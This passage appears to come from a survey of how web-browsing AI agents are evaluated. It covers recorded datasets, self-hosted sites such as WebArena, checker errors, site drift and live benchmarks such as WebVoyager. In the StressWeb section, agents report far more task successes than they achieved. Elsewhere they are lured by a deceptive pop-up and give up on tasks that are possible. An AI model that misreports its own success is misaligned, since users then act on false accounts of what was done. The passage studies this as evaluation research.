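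Deng and colleagues supplied anonymous accounts for Mind2Web and told workers not to enter personal information. To avoid disturbing the sites and their users, they also added an operation called "Click (Fake)". When a worker chose it for the last click of an appointment booking, for example, the tool recorded a normal click but did not perform it. An agent trained on the data therefore sees which button to press but not what follows, such as a confirmation page or a message that the slot has just been taken.

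They also chose only sites that worked with their recording tool, and had workers close pop-ups and solve CAPTCHAs before the recording began. A recording of the restaurant booking would therefore omit the cookie notice, as well as the consequences of the final click, but it could still include the calendar.

WebLINX also includes some logins. The annotators used shared accounts created for the project, and in some recordings the instructor gives the navigator an email address and password. But they were instructed to stop before any action with a real effect, such as booking a table, so a WebLINX demonstration of the restaurant task would end one click before the reservation.

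*WebChain* highlights its logged-in tasks, which human annotators recorded on live websites. Automated collection often fails on such tasks because sites detect the program or demand a CAPTCHA. But accounts made for a project, like those used for Mind2Web and WebLINX, are unlikely to hold the years of orders, saved addresses and loyalty points that a real customer's account might.

### The case for recordings

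Recordings can cover many sites because nobody has to rebuild the sites. *WebChain* has 31,725 demonstrations of about ten steps each, recorded on 428 sites. Fan and colleagues trained a small model on 4,000 of its steps, then 20,000, then all of them, and its accuracy on held-out recordings improved each time. This shows that earlier corpora were too small to get the full benefit of imitation learning, but it doesn't establish how much better the model would do on a live site.

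The payments to workers were modest. Rico cost $19,200, or about two dollars an app. Mind2Web paid $0.80 for each approved task, or about $1,900 for the whole dataset before bonuses and small fees for proposals. WebLINX paid an average of $2.58 per demonstration, or about $6,000 in total. These figures exclude the researchers' own time, which was considerable for Mind2Web because its researchers checked every demonstration themselves.

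*BrowserForge* (2026) describes human annotation of multi-step tasks as slow and costly, and cites an automated system that produced more than 94,000 trajectories by exploring websites. Some developers now combine the two methods. *MolmoWeb* (2026) uses human demonstrations recorded with a browser extension and a large number of trajectories from an AI agent. It keeps only the agent trajectories that a judge model labels successful, and people check the human recordings one by one.

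Once a recording exists, using it is safe because the agent sends no requests to the live website, even when it makes a mistake such as choosing the wrong restaurant. The agent also learns from every step, not just from a reward at the end. Mind2Web's 1,009 training tasks, for example, supply several thousand pairs of a page and a sensible next action.

Recordings are also exactly repeatable, so two research groups can test their agents on the same page years apart, even if the real site has changed. This is common. When Xue and colleagues sampled 650 Mind2Web tasks, 47% were no longer valid or had outdated recorded paths. They prefer live tests for judging how good agents are, but accept that saved pages help developers try out changes quickly.

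## How close do self-hosted sites such as WebArena come to real ones?

A self-hosted site is a whole website that researchers run on their own machines, usually with open-source software filled with realistic data. An agent can follow links on it that would not work in recorded pages because nobody clicked them during the recording. WebArena, from 2023, is the best-known collection of such sites.

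Zhou and colleagues chose what to build by going through about 200 examples from their own browsing histories and picking the four most prominent categories, which were shopping, forums, software development and content management (here, running an online store). They set up one site for each and added a map, a calculator, a scratchpad, an offline English Wikipedia and some user manuals. The table lists the five main sites, with task counts from *Environment Maps* (2026), which tested whether a structured description of these sites helps agents.

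| Site | Software | Contents | Tasks on this site alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shop | Adobe Magento | About 90,000 products | 187 |
| Store management | Magento's administration pages | Sample data from the official guide | 182 |
| Code host | GitLab | 300 code repositories, over 1,000 accounts | 180 |
| Map | OpenStreetMap | The northeastern United States | 109 |
| Forum | Postmill | 95 discussion groups, 127,390 posts | 106 |

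The other 48 tasks involve more than one site.

Some of these sites are closer to real ones than others. The code host runs GitLab, and the shop runs Magento, which real shops also use. The forum runs Postmill, which only resembles Reddit, although the posts come from Reddit. Zhou and colleagues included discussion groups about northeastern cities so that a task could combine the forum with the map.

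Each site comes as a Docker image, a package that holds the software, database and everything else the site needs. To reset a site, researchers delete the running copy, called a container, and start a new one from the image. This takes between a few seconds and a minute.

Resetting a self-hosted site only helps if researchers do it often enough. WebArena keeps its state from one task to the next, so changes made in one task can spoil a later one, as Kerboua, Pesaran Zadeh and colleagues (2026) point out in *WebArena-Pro*. Their benchmark, a newer set of 20 self-hosted sites, starts a fresh container for every task.

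### One task, from instruction to verdict

Zhou and colleagues wrote 241 task templates with blanks, such as "create a {{site1}} account identical to my {{site2}} one", and filled them in different ways to make 812 tasks, about 3.3 per template. Tasks from the same template can differ a lot in difficulty. For example, "Fork all repos from Facebook" takes more steps than "Fork metaseq" because the agent has to copy many code repositories instead of one.

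Some tasks require the agent to find information, some to reach a certain page, and some to change something. A few are deliberately impossible. For example, the shop doesn't publish a phone number, so an agent asked for one should answer "N/A".

One of the forum tasks is: Post to ask "whether I need a car in NYC". The agent starts out logged in. It has to find the New York discussion group, open the form for a new post, write the question and submit it, all within 30 steps. It then issues a stop action, and the checker takes over:

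1. A program finds the address of the latest post and opens it.
2. It checks that the address contains "/f/nyc", which shows that the post is in the right group.
3. It checks that the text contains "a car in NYC".

If both checks pass, the agent scores 1. The agent's route doesn't matter, which is a clear advantage over scoring each step against a recording. But the rule about wording is crude. It would fail a post that asks "Do I need to own a car in New York?" and pass one that offers to sell "a car in NYC".

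When the task is to answer a question, the checker compares the agent's answer with a reference answer in one of three ways. It can require an exact match, require certain words to appear in the answer, or use GPT-4 to judge whether the two answers mean the same thing. The GPT-4 check is for answers that people can write in many ways, such as "2h58min" and "2 hour 58 minutes". Zhou and colleagues checked 40 of GPT-4's verdicts by hand and agreed with 39.

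### Scores from 2023 to 2026

In WebArena's original tests, the best agent used GPT-4 and completed 14.41% of the tasks. Five computer science graduate students tried one task from each of 170 templates and completed 78.24%. About half of their failures came from misreading the instruction or leaving something out.

GPT-4 often gave up too early. When its prompt included an instruction that it could declare a task impossible, it did so on 54.9% of the possible tasks and scored 11.70% overall. Removing that instruction raised the score to 14.41%.

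OpenAI's Operator scored 58.1% on WebArena in January 2025, and by 2026 several agents had scored above 70%. The scores below come from Steel.dev's public results table, the *NorthCUA Technical Report* (2026) and *cotomi Act* (Oyamada, Takeoka and colleagues, 2026). *cotomi Act* also lists which agents had received hints.

| Agent (2026) | Score on WebArena | What was different |
|---|---|---|
| cotomi Act | 75.7% | People checked every verdict and corrected the errors |
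| WebTactix | 74.3% | The score leaves out 13 tasks |
| Qwen-UI-Agent | 73.6% | Its developers corrected some reference answers and checkers |
| OpAgent | 71.6% | The prompts contained hints about the particular sites |

These agents are clearly far better than GPT-4 was in 2023, but the differences between them are small enough that differences in the rules could explain them. *Surfer 2* (2025) describes another arrangement, in which the agent gets a special prompt for each category of site and five copies of GPT-4.1 vote on whether some answers are correct.

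On the 179 WebArena tasks with human results, cotomi Act scored 80.4% and people scored 78.2%. The difference of about four tasks is too small to show that the agent is better than a person, but the scores do show that WebArena has little room left to measure further progress.

### An account that is already open

A WebArena agent normally starts a task already logged in, because the software first loads a saved cookie for an account. The accounts have realistic histories. The shop customer has placed more than 35 orders over two years, so the answer to "When was the last time I bought shampoo" depends on that account's orders. The GitLab user maintains several popular projects, and the store manager has full control of the store.

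This conflicts with *WebHarbor*'s comparison table, which lists WebArena as requiring login through the page itself. The standard setup logs the agent in automatically. If the agent does need to sign in, its prompt gives the address of a page listing every account name and password, and it would not need to fetch a code from a phone.

Newer versions also automate login. The software for WebArena-Pro fills in the login form before it hands the browser to the agent. A February 2026 announcement on the PyPI page for *WebArena-Verified*, a corrected version of the benchmark, describes new site images with automatic login.

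WebArena starts the agent in a logged-in account, so it can test actions that most live benchmarks avoid, such as placing orders, deleting reviews, changing privacy settings and publishing posts.

### Pictures and office software

Most agents tested on WebArena in 2023 read only text. *VisualWebArena* (2024) adds tasks that require an agent to see the page. It has 910 tasks on three sites: WebArena's shop and forum, and a new site for classified advertisements. One task is to buy the television with the widest bezel (the frame around the screen), and another is to buy the cheapest cereal with a cartoon character on the box. Some instructions include a picture. Relying on images makes the tasks closer to ordinary browsing, because shoppers often choose by appearance and sellers don't describe everything in words. The sites are still the same kind of self-hosted software.

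*WorkArena* (2024) runs on ServiceNow, a real commercial platform that companies use to handle IT requests, staff records and similar office work. In the paper's example, an IT worker setting up accounts for new employees checks a dashboard, filters a list of requests, fills in forms to create user profiles, and orders laptops from a catalogue. WorkArena's 33 types of task cover each of these steps, and varying the details produces 19,912 separate tasks.

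The checkers can be strict because each task leaves an exact record. According to *WorkForceAgent-R1* (2025), the checker for a catalogue order tests for the right items with the right specifications. *WorkArena++* (2024) describes the original tasks as trivial for people and adds 682 harder ones that combine several steps and require planning.

WorkArena runs on remote copies of ServiceNow, which researchers get through the company's developer programme, so it isn't strictly self-hosted. Researchers can't freeze the whole system in their own container, as they can with WebArena's shop, but they get the menus and forms that office workers use, with a page structure that nobody simplified for a test. But it is only one product, and the login problem remains. In the tests for *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* (2026), the prompt tells the agent that its browser is already logged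 in to ServiceNow.

### When the checker is wrong

Access to a self-hosted site's database ought to make verdicts on whether an agent succeeded more reliable than they are on live sites. Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues (2025), in *AgentRewardBench*, tested this by having people review the verdicts. They ran four language models on tasks from five benchmarks, including 100 from WebArena, and collected 1,302 trajectories. Six experts on web agents used the screenshots, actions and reasoning in each trajectory to judge whether the agent had succeeded.

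| Model | WebArena success according to experts | According to the official checker |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 55.1% | 30.8% |
| GPT-4o | 42.3% | 25.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 33.3% | 29.5% |
| Llama 3.3 | 22.4% | 18.4% |

In one case, the task was to name the national park closest to the largest city in Maine. An agent answered in a full sentence that the closest park to Portland was Acadia National Park. The checker required the answer to be exactly "Acadia National Park", so the agent got a 0.

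The checker was unreliable for comparing models because it lowered some scores much more than others. It lowered Claude's score by 24 points, but Qwen's and Llama's by only about 4. It also ranked Qwen above GPT-4o, while the experts scored GPT-4o 9 points higher.

The checker made errors in the other direction too. On WebArena, it credited only 53.8% of the runs the experts considered successful, and the experts rejected 21% of the runs it did credit. Judge models did not solve the problem. One based on GPT-4o overestimated Claude's success rate, putting it at 64.1%, and none of the 12 judges tested was right about more than 70% of the runs it called successful.

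The gap may be a different size across WebArena as a whole. Lù and colleagues drew up to eight tasks from each combination of site and checking method, so rare checking methods count for more in their sample than in the full benchmark. The experts' verdicts were also imperfect, as a second expert who reviewed GPT-4o's WebArena runs agreed with the first 89.3% of the time.

Results on the other benchmarks suggest that the checker's accuracy depends heavily on the kind of task. On VisualWebArena, the checker put GPT-4o's success rate at 17.4%, compared with the experts' 35.9%. On the basic WorkArena tasks, it credited 91.9% of the successful runs and no failed ones, probably because a form or an order leaves little room for different wording. On the harder WorkArena++ tasks, it credited only 38.5% of the successful runs, so using a real product isn't enough to keep the checker from missing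 successes.

Newer models still lose points in this way. *Auditing Web Agent Evaluation on WebArena-Lite* (Gan, He and colleagues, 2026) reviewed the failures of an agent based on GPT-5.5. *VisualAgentBench* (2024) had selected the 165 tasks in WebArena-Lite and repaired 30 of them by hand because of wrong reference answers, overly strict rules or faults in the sites. Even so, the review raised the agent's success rate by between 5.45 and 8.49 percentage points, depending on how the agent was set up. In the best setup, successes rose from 51 to 63. The review covered only runs that the checker had failed, so its corrections could only raise the scores.

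Their results show how a checker can mislead developers. In one comparison, raising the limit from 15 steps to 25 seemed to make the agent worse, cutting its successes from 49 to 43. After the review, the totals were 58 and 57, so nearly all of the apparent drop came from the checker.

### Repairing the benchmark

*WebArena Verified* keeps the original sites but corrects the tasks and checkers. Its developers audited all 812 tasks, fixed reference answers and reworded ambiguous instructions. They describe the original faults as part of "normal benchmark maturation" and see no flaw in the general approach.

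In the new version, the agent has to answer in a fixed format. ServiceNow's *WebArena-Verified* documentation gives the example of a task to find the monthly number of successful orders from January to May 2023. The agent's answer lists the type of task (retrieving data), the outcome (success) and the five numbers. The checker, which needs no judge model, converts "Jan" and "January" to the same form before comparing the answer with the reference, so the spelling of a month no longer affects the result.

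Stating the type of task also lets the new checker fail an agent that opens the page with the right information but never reports it. The original checker could pass such an agent.

The checker also reads a recording of the traffic between the browser and the site, which shows what the agent opened, sent or changed. Researchers can use these recordings to rescore old runs after correcting a scoring rule, without starting the sites.

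The repairs reduced the number of wrongly failed runs by about 11% for the one baseline agent that the developers tested. That is modest compared with what Lù and colleagues found, though the two studies used different agents and tasks. Scores on the repaired version are not directly comparable with the older ones, so the 67.3% that OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.4* reports on it does not mean that GPT-5.4 is worse than the agents that scored above 70% on the original. The name WebArena Verified Hard is also ambiguous, because that subset had 137 tasks in the paper and has 258 in the later release.

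Self-hosted sites can also decay, though more slowly than live ones, because somebody has to keep their files available. *Web$hell* (2026) ran the repaired benchmark without 23 of its 812 tasks because the copy of Wikipedia was no longer available to download.

### What the sites leave out

WebArena has one shop, one forum and one code host, so an agent never has to deal with a second shop whose menus work differently. It has no site that takes reservations. Developers can also tune an agent to these few sites. In *Environment Maps*, an agent completed 14.2% of the tasks unaided and 28.2% with a structured description of the sites. Oyamada and colleagues found a similar effect on WorkArena, where their agent completed about 75% of the catalogue orders at first and about 99% once it could look up 48 written procedures for them. This is useful for a company that wants to automate its own ServiceNow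 platform, but a diner who sends an agent to an unfamiliar booking site has no such procedures to give it.

Kerboua and colleagues tried to add variety with their 20 sites, modelled on services such as Slack, Spotify and Airbnb. Two of them, NextCloud and MyDrive, both store files but organise folders and permissions differently, so an agent that can use one won't necessarily manage the other. The best agents completed 62.3% of all tasks. On the 26 travel tasks, the closest to booking a restaurant table, the best score was 57.7%. The tasks differ from WebArena's, so the lower scores don't show how much of the difficulty comes from the variety of designs. Replicas such as REAL instead imitate particular commercial websites.

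Many of the obstacles on a commercial site serve its owner, who sells advertising, asks for consent to tracking, promotes a newsletter and tries to keep bots out. Researchers who install a shop on their own server have no reason to add these obstacles. When *WAREX* introduced network failures and pop-ups into WebArena and two other benchmarks, agents' success rates fell significantly.

WebArena also has little personalisation. Its accounts have order histories and posts, but every agent gets the same few accounts. On a large commercial site, the home page, search results and offers can all depend on who is visiting, where they are and what they have viewed before.

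The sites also have no other users, so nobody replies to the agent's question about cars in New York. The Wikipedia copy dates from May 2023.

### The case for matched conditions

Zhou and colleagues knew they were giving up some realism. They argue that CAPTCHAs and unpredictable changes on live sites make it harder to compare agents fairly over time. Kerboua and colleagues add that failures are easier to reproduce on a self-hosted site.

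Oyamada and colleagues tested 39 versions of their agent's software on 82 tasks, three times each, for a total of nearly 9,600 runs. One change, giving the agent a plain description of what had changed on the page, such as a new Submit button, raised the success rate from 40.6% to 53.3%. All the versions ran on the same sites with the same contents, so a redesigned page or a sold-out product can't explain the improvement.

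This is a good argument for using self-hosted sites to compare versions of an agent, but the comparison only works if the rest of the test is the same too. A score of 75% on WebArena also doesn't mean that an agent has a 75% chance of success on the web. The top agents of 2026 were tested on the same sites, but with different hints, task sets and criteria for success. The software around the model matters just as much. On the same WebArena-Pro sites, Gemini 3.1 Pro completed 30.3% of the tasks with one agent program and 48.0% with another.

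## How much do real sites change, and how much does that hurt agents?

WebArena's shop still sells the products it sold in 2023, on the same pages. Live sites change over months and years as their owners redesign pages, remove features and replace products. Problems can also arise during a single visit, when a page loads slowly, returns an error or shows a pop-up over the button the agent needs. Researchers measure the long-term changes by rechecking old tasks, and study the short-term problems mostly by causing them on purpose.

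### How fast tasks expire

Two groups rechecked tasks from Mind2Web, the recorded corpus from 2023. About a year after its release, *WebCanvas* (Pan, Kong and colleagues, 2024) found that 96 of 780 sampled tasks (12%) had "completely expired". About two years after release, Xue and colleagues found that 47% of their 650 sampled tasks were invalid or had outdated recorded paths.

A half-life puts these figures on the same scale. If tasks expire at a constant rate, and a share f has gone after t years, the time until half have gone is:

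half-life = t × ln 2 / −ln(1 − f)

This gives 1 × 0.693 / 0.128, or about 5.4 years, for the first check and 2 × 0.693 / 0.635, or about 2.2 years, for the second. The table also includes three estimates from the upkeep of two live benchmarks based on Mind2Web.

| What counted as lost | Tasks | Time elapsed | Share lost | Half-life |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mind2Web: expired tasks | 780 | 1 year | 12% | 5.4 years |
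| Mind2Web: invalid tasks and outdated paths | 650 | about 2 years | 47% | 2.2 years |
| Mind2Web-Live: expired tasks | 542 | 3 months | 1.3% | 13 years |
| Mind2Web-Live: expired tasks and changed paths | 542 | 3 months | 3.3% | 5.1 years |
| Online-Mind2Web: replaced tasks | 300 | 9 months | 15% | 3.1 years |

The first two rows describe the same corpus, but their rates differ by more than a factor of two. At the slower rate, only about 23% of tasks would be gone after two years.

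Much of the difference probably comes from what each group counted. Pan and colleagues excluded every task that mentioned a specific date or time before sampling. A task to reserve a table on a particular Saturday in 2023 becomes impossible the next day, even if the booking site never changes. Xue and colleagues sampled from the whole corpus and also counted tasks whose recorded path no longer matched the site, whereas Pan and colleagues recorded a new path for such tasks and kept them.

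Of the 542 Mind2Web-Live tasks, 7 expired in three months and the paths of another 11 changed. The two Mind2Web-Live rows therefore give a half-life of about 13 years counting only expired tasks, and about 5 years counting changed paths too. Seven tasks are too few for a precise rate, and 13 years is probably too optimistic for web tasks in general because all 542 had already survived the first year.

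The last row comes from the maintenance log of *Online-Mind2Web*, which started with 300 tasks in spring 2025. Its maintainers updated 36 tasks in November 2025 and ten more by January 2, 2026. Some of the updated tasks were on sites with CAPTCHAs, which a person could still get past. The replacements don't always last, and three of the six tasks updated in April 2025 were updated again in November.

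If a live benchmark loses 12% of its tasks in a year and nobody repairs or replaces them, even a perfect agent can score at most 88%. An agent tested later can look worse than one tested earlier for this reason alone.

Recorded paths go out of date sooner than the tasks. Software testers have the same problem with scripts that click through a website to check that it still works. Research cited in *SkillShift-Bench* (Chen, Zhou and Li, 2026) found that these scripts break mostly because an element has moved or its label in the code has changed, and less often because the feature is gone. An agent that reads the page afresh may easily find a button that has moved, but a fixed script, or a checker that looks for the button in its old place, will fail.

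### Scoring milestones instead of paths

Pan and colleagues tried to make scoring less sensitive to site changes. Their live benchmark, Mind2Web-Live, checks only whether an agent reaches "key nodes", the states that every successful attempt must pass through.

One task is to find top-rated upcoming adventure films on the review site Rotten Tomatoes. An agent can start from the site's home page or a search engine, and can filter by genre before or after sorting. Every route includes reaching the page of upcoming films, selecting the adventure genre and sorting by popularity, so these are the task's three key nodes. The tasks average 8.4 recorded steps and 4.5 key nodes.

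Where possible, the checker looks at the web address, because a redesign is less likely to change addresses than buttons. For a search on Yelp for parking with free wi-fi, it checks that the address contains "WiFi.free". An agent gets a point for each key node it reaches and completes the task only if it reaches them all. The best agent, based on GPT-4, reached 48.8% of the key nodes and completed 23.1% of the 104 test tasks.

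Only 46 of the 104 test tasks could be judged complete just from the agent reaching the last key node, so checking only the end of each task would have been simpler but less reliable.

Key nodes still depend on the site. When an action doesn't change the page's address, the checker has to identify the element involved. One task on the games store Steam requires a click on an element at an exact position in the page's structure, so adding a container around the button could break the check. Xue and colleagues call the method less reliable for this reason, and also criticise the small number of test tasks. Annotators can also overlook a valid route, and an agent that takes it then loses points for skipping a step that wasn't essential.

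Someone therefore has to keep repairing the benchmark. Software replays the recorded steps and reports where they fail, and a person then fixes or deletes the task. Each repair took about half as much human work as the original annotation. Excluding dates also limits the benchmark, because it rules out most bookings, such as reserving a table for Saturday.

Live sites also vary from one visitor to another. Pan and colleagues found that a GPT-3.5 agent completed 16.5% of tasks when run from the United States, 21.2% from Singapore and 8.7% from the United Kingdom. Repeated runs from the United States varied by about two percentage points, so chance is unlikely to explain the British result. Regional versions of sites or additional cookie notices might explain it.

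### Does drift make agents worse?

Expired tasks are a problem for the benchmark. Site changes may also make agents worse at tasks that are still possible, but this is difficult to measure on live sites.

Pan and colleagues compared MindAct, the agent trained on Mind2Web's 2023 recordings, with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. On the recordings, MindAct had the highest step accuracy, 44.3% compared with 28.4% for GPT-4. On the live sites a year later, it came last, reaching 25.5% of the key nodes compared with 41.1% for GPT-4. The researchers concluded that its training had not carried over well. But the comparison covered only 40 tasks, and moving to live sites changed the scoring and let the agents take other routes, so it doesn't isolate the effect of a year of changes to the sites.

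TimeWarp, a benchmark by Ishmam and Marino, isolates changes in design. It has an encyclopedia, a news site and a shop, each in six versions modelled on different eras of the web, with the same contents and the same 231 goals in every version. The early versions are plain and sometimes put the search box at the bottom of the page, while a modern one has icons and pop-up advertisements. People completed about 97% of the tasks in every version.

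The agents in these tests were small open models. One of them, Qwen-3 4B, scored between 18% and 23% on all six versions without special training when it read the accessibility tree. After training on the oldest version alone, it scored 23.0% on that version, 19.1% on the second, 16.5% on the third, 15.2% on the fourth and 9.7% on the fifth. This training raised its score on the oldest version by only one point and lowered its score on the fifth by nine, from 18.8%. When the researchers trained it on five versions, it scored 29.7% on the sixth, which was not used in training.

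The effect of site changes also depends on how the agent sees the page. Qwen-3 VL 8B, a model that accepts both text and images, varied by about 8 points between versions of a site when it read text, but by 19 points when it worked from screenshots with labelled elements. A redesign usually changes a page's look more than its underlying structure.

These versions span decades of web design, so the losses are probably larger than a year or two of ordinary site changes would cause. The results still suggest that site changes hurt most when an agent has learned one particular design.

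### After an upgrade

Chen and colleagues tested a more ordinary kind of change, in which a website moves to a new version or theme of the same software. They used GitLab, Magento and the publishing system WordPress. They tested four agents that store "skills", procedures learned from earlier tasks that they can reuse without planning every click again. The agents learned their skills on the original sites, then attempted 355 tasks on both the original and changed sites.

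The researchers did not change the instruction, the relevant items (such as a particular product or post) or the success criteria. They checked by hand that each task was possible in every condition. The four agents' average success rate fell from 46.4% on the original sites to 35.5% on the changed ones.

Some of that drop may have occurred because a new version can be harder for any agent, not because the skills were outdated. But part of the loss was avoidable. In a separate comparison, Chen and colleagues added a step that checks whether each proposed action is possible on the current page before the agent takes it. With the same stored skills, average success across all conditions rose from 37.9% to 41.3%.

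The same experiment also tested disturbances during a visit. Changing the layout and page code of the original sites lowered success from 46.4% to 41.1%. Adding pop-up windows that blocked the page until the agent dealt with them lowered it to 22.0%, a much larger drop than the upgrade caused. With both the upgrade and the blocking windows, success was 15.4%.

### Errors added through a proxy

*WAREX* can add faults to an existing benchmark without changing the benchmark itself or the agent. It uses a proxy, a program that all traffic between the agent's browser and the website passes through. The proxy decrypts each page, changes it if a rule applies, then encrypts it again and sends it on, leaving the website's server unaffected. Each rule specifies the kind of fault and when it occurs, such as the first time the agent opens a certain page, every third time, or a set number of times at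 random.

The researchers tested three faults:

- A network error delays the page by 10 seconds and then shows an error page in its place.
- A server error returns code 500, which means that something went wrong on the website's side.
- A script delay holds back the page's JavaScript for 10 seconds, so some buttons or images are missing or don't work.

A person would refresh the page in all three cases, but the agents, all based on GPT-4o, often didn't. The table shows their success rates on WebArena, on the replicas in REAL, and on WebVoyager's live sites. The last column shows the result when the prompt included an instruction to refresh the page after a temporary error.

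| Benchmark | No added fault | Server error | Network error | Network error, told to refresh |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebArena (660 tasks) | 12.4% | 5.3% | 3.7% | 7.1% |
| REAL (112 tasks) | 17.0% | 7.1% | 4.5% | 3.6% |
| WebVoyager (643 tasks) | 42.0% | 30.0% | 2.0% | 41.0% |

On WebArena, network errors cut the average attempt from 12.6 steps to 3.2 because the agent often declared the task impossible and stopped. WebVoyager's agent handled server errors better because its software sends it to Google when a page fails. This works if only one site is down, but not if the connection appears to be broken.

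Advising the agent to refresh the page restored almost all of the lost success on WebVoyager, which suggests that the agent could recover but didn't try refreshing on its own. On REAL, the same advice didn't help with network errors. The published version of *WAREX* (2026) also trained a small open model on examples of recovery from failures, and the model's rate of recovering from errors rose by 88.9% in relative terms.

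Script delays had almost no effect on agents in WebVoyager, which uses live sites, but hurt them in the WebArena and REAL sandboxes. The proxy delayed only five requests per task, and live sites load many scripts. The sandboxes load few, so each delay was more likely to disable something important. The same fault can therefore do more damage in a sandbox than on a live site.

Agents usually coped with harmless pop-ups that had a close button. A deceptive pop-up offered free bitcoin for clicking "accept", which led to a different website. GPT-4o clicked it in 97% of the REAL tasks, and the lowest rate among the three models tested was 87%.

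### Clicks that do nothing

*StressWeb* builds the disturbances into its ten generated sites. Each of its 149 tasks runs once on the clean site and once under each of six disturbances. The score is the share of intermediate checks passed, which is more lenient than a success rate. These are the averages for the eight models:

| Condition | Checks passed |
|---|---|
| Clean site | 54% |
| Redundant and misleading page code | 50% |
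| Clicks and typing fail at random | 46% |
| Text resized, elements rotated or moved | 46% |
| Pop-ups with varying instructions | 43% |
| Some buttons need a double click, and the page explains this | 31% |
| Some buttons need a double click, with no explanation | 26% |

People passed every check in every condition. When each action had a 0.35 probability of failing at random, they needed 10.3 steps on average, up from 7.0. Repeating each failed action until it worked would take about 10.8 steps on average (7.0 / 0.65), which suggests that people did this.

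The agents often didn't notice that an action had failed. They reported more successes than they achieved even on the clean sites, and under the worst disturbance they claimed up to 5.3 times as many as they achieved. A false report of success could be worse than giving up, because someone who wanted a table on Saturday would turn up at the restaurant without a reservation.

The double-click rule hurt agents' performance the most, but it is also the least realistic disturbance because very few websites require double clicks. The result shows how poorly agents adapt to an unfamiliar rule. The 11-point drop from pop-ups is a more useful estimate of how much performance agents lose on ordinary websites.

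Newer models are also vulnerable. *RealGUINoise* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested seven agent programs, one running on Claude Opus 4.8 and six on GPT-5.5, with 42 kinds of disturbance on saved copies of websites and in phone apps. A task counted as completed if at least one of three attempts succeeded. The disturbances reduced every program's completion rate by between 13.8% and 78.6% in relative terms. Since six of the seven programs used the same model, much of that range must come from the software around the model or from the tasks and devices.

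All these experiments hold the task fixed and vary only the conditions. If an agent books the table on the clean site but fails when a pop-up appears, the pop-up is very likely the reason, especially if the result holds over many tasks. Comparing a WebArena score with a live score can't isolate a cause in this way, because the tasks, site designs and scoring methods also differ. But each experiment measures only one cause of the gap between sandboxes and live sites, so it can't show how large that cause is relative to the others.

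### How often do real sites misbehave?

The effect on a real user depends on how often the disturbances happen. If a share p of tasks runs into a fault, the overall success rate is:

(1 − p) × success without the fault + p × success with it

In the WebArena test, network errors reduced success from 12.4% to 3.7%. If they affected only one task in twenty, the overall rate would be 12.0%, and most benchmarks would be too small to detect the difference. *WAREX* justifies its choice of faults with studies of web failures published between 2005 and 2011. Those studies support the claim that such faults occur on real sites, but they don't show how often a web agent would meet one today.

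*StressWeb* calls its settings "moderate", but if 35% of actions fail, only about 5% of seven-step tasks (0.65⁷) will have no failed actions. With a 1% failure rate, about 93% would have none. The paper describes its disturbances as "controlled abstractions" of real variation. Wu and colleagues chose disturbances that are common on real devices, which again is evidence about the kinds of disturbance, not their rates. Developers who build noise into generated sites also have to decide how much is realistic.

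The measured drops are therefore best read as the effect of a particular fault once an agent meets it. They probably overstate how much temporary errors hurt agents on average. But cookie notices and newsletter offers are so common that a test with a pop-up in every task may be close to normal browsing.

Other features of these tests could make them too easy. *StressWeb* applies one disturbance at a time, while a real page can be slow, cluttered and covered by a cookie notice at the same time. In the upgrade experiment, combining two changes gave a lower score than either alone. Most of the added faults are also temporary, or go away once the agent responds correctly. *AgentHeal* (2026) deals with barriers that stay in place, such as login walls, paywalls, regional restrictions and deleted pages. The agent then has to find the information somewhere else or report that it can't.

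Tests on the live web also suggest that agents face lasting barriers. *BrowserArena* collects tasks from users, runs agents on the open web and has people comment on individual steps. It found that agents consistently failed at solving CAPTCHAs, removing pop-up banners and going directly to a web address. Of these, only pop-ups appear in the fault experiments above. Slow pages and server errors are not on the list, either because they are rare or because agents on the live web usually recover from them.

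## What do scores on live sites show, and how far can they be trusted?

A test on live sites includes whatever obstacles the sites present that day, whereas a fault experiment adds one at a time. Live scores ought therefore to be the best evidence of what agents can do for users, but they can differ widely between benchmarks. In early 2025, several developers reported success rates near 90% on WebVoyager, then the most widely used live benchmark. Within months, two of the same agents scored 30% and 61% on a second live benchmark.

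### WebVoyager and the 90% scores

*WebVoyager* (He, Yao and colleagues, 2024) uses 643 tasks on 15 popular sites, including Amazon, Booking, Allrecipes and Google Flights, and excludes sites that require a login or a CAPTCHA. The researchers rewrote some Mind2Web tasks as examples, had GPT-4 Turbo generate more in the same style, and checked the results by hand. Only 22.3% of the tasks have a complete list of correct answers that the researchers expected to stay correct for a while. The other tasks are open-ended, have too many valid answers to list, or depend on information that changes, such as a flight price.

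A fixed checker can't grade tasks like these, so people graded the runs. He and colleagues also tried GPT-4V as a judge, giving it the agent's answer and the last few screenshots. Its verdicts matched the human graders' 85.3% of the time. Their agent completed 59.1% of the tasks. Within about a year, OpenAI reported 87% for Operator, Google DeepMind reported up to 90.5% for Project Mariner, and the developers of Browser Use, an open-source program that lets a language model operate a browser, reported 89%.

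Xue and colleagues then tested how many of the tasks need a web agent. They wrote a program that runs one Google search, opens one of the results and looks for the answer there. It never fills in a form, sets a filter or follows a second link. On a sample of 100 WebVoyager tasks, it succeeded 51% of the time.

A language model may be able to answer some tasks from memory, without a search. In *Emergence WebVoyager*, Akkil, Allaham and colleagues (2026) checked all 643 tasks by hand and estimated that about 15% ask for well-known facts or something equally easy to look up, such as the men's 100-metre world record.

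A user who wants to know when a restaurant closes won't mind if the agent got the answer from Google. The shortcut matters only when people take the score as evidence that an agent can operate websites, as many did with the 90% scores.

### One benchmark, eleven procedures

The scores also weren't comparable with each other. Akkil and colleagues looked at 11 published WebVoyager evaluations and found that they differed in almost every respect that could affect the result:

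- **Tasks.** Browser Use's developers removed 55 tasks as impossible, though Akkil and colleagues consider many of these merely difficult. The developers of another agent, Skyvern, removed 8 and made others easier. A search for a five-star cookie recipe became a search for one with at least 4.5 stars.
- **Dates.** More than 75 tasks mention dates that have since passed. One team moved them forward by eight months, and many others didn't explain what they did. A later date can mean more clicks through a calendar.
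- **Location.** One agent ran from India and another from the United States. The developers of the rest didn't give a location.
- **Blocked pages.** Some teams counted a CAPTCHA as a failure. Most didn't report how they handled them.
- **Grading.** Some teams used people, and others used judge models that saw anywhere from 1 to 15 screenshots.

Removing 55 tasks could have raised Browser Use's score by several points. Its 89% success rate on the remaining 588 tasks is about 523 successes. If all 55 removed tasks counted as failures, the score would be 81%.

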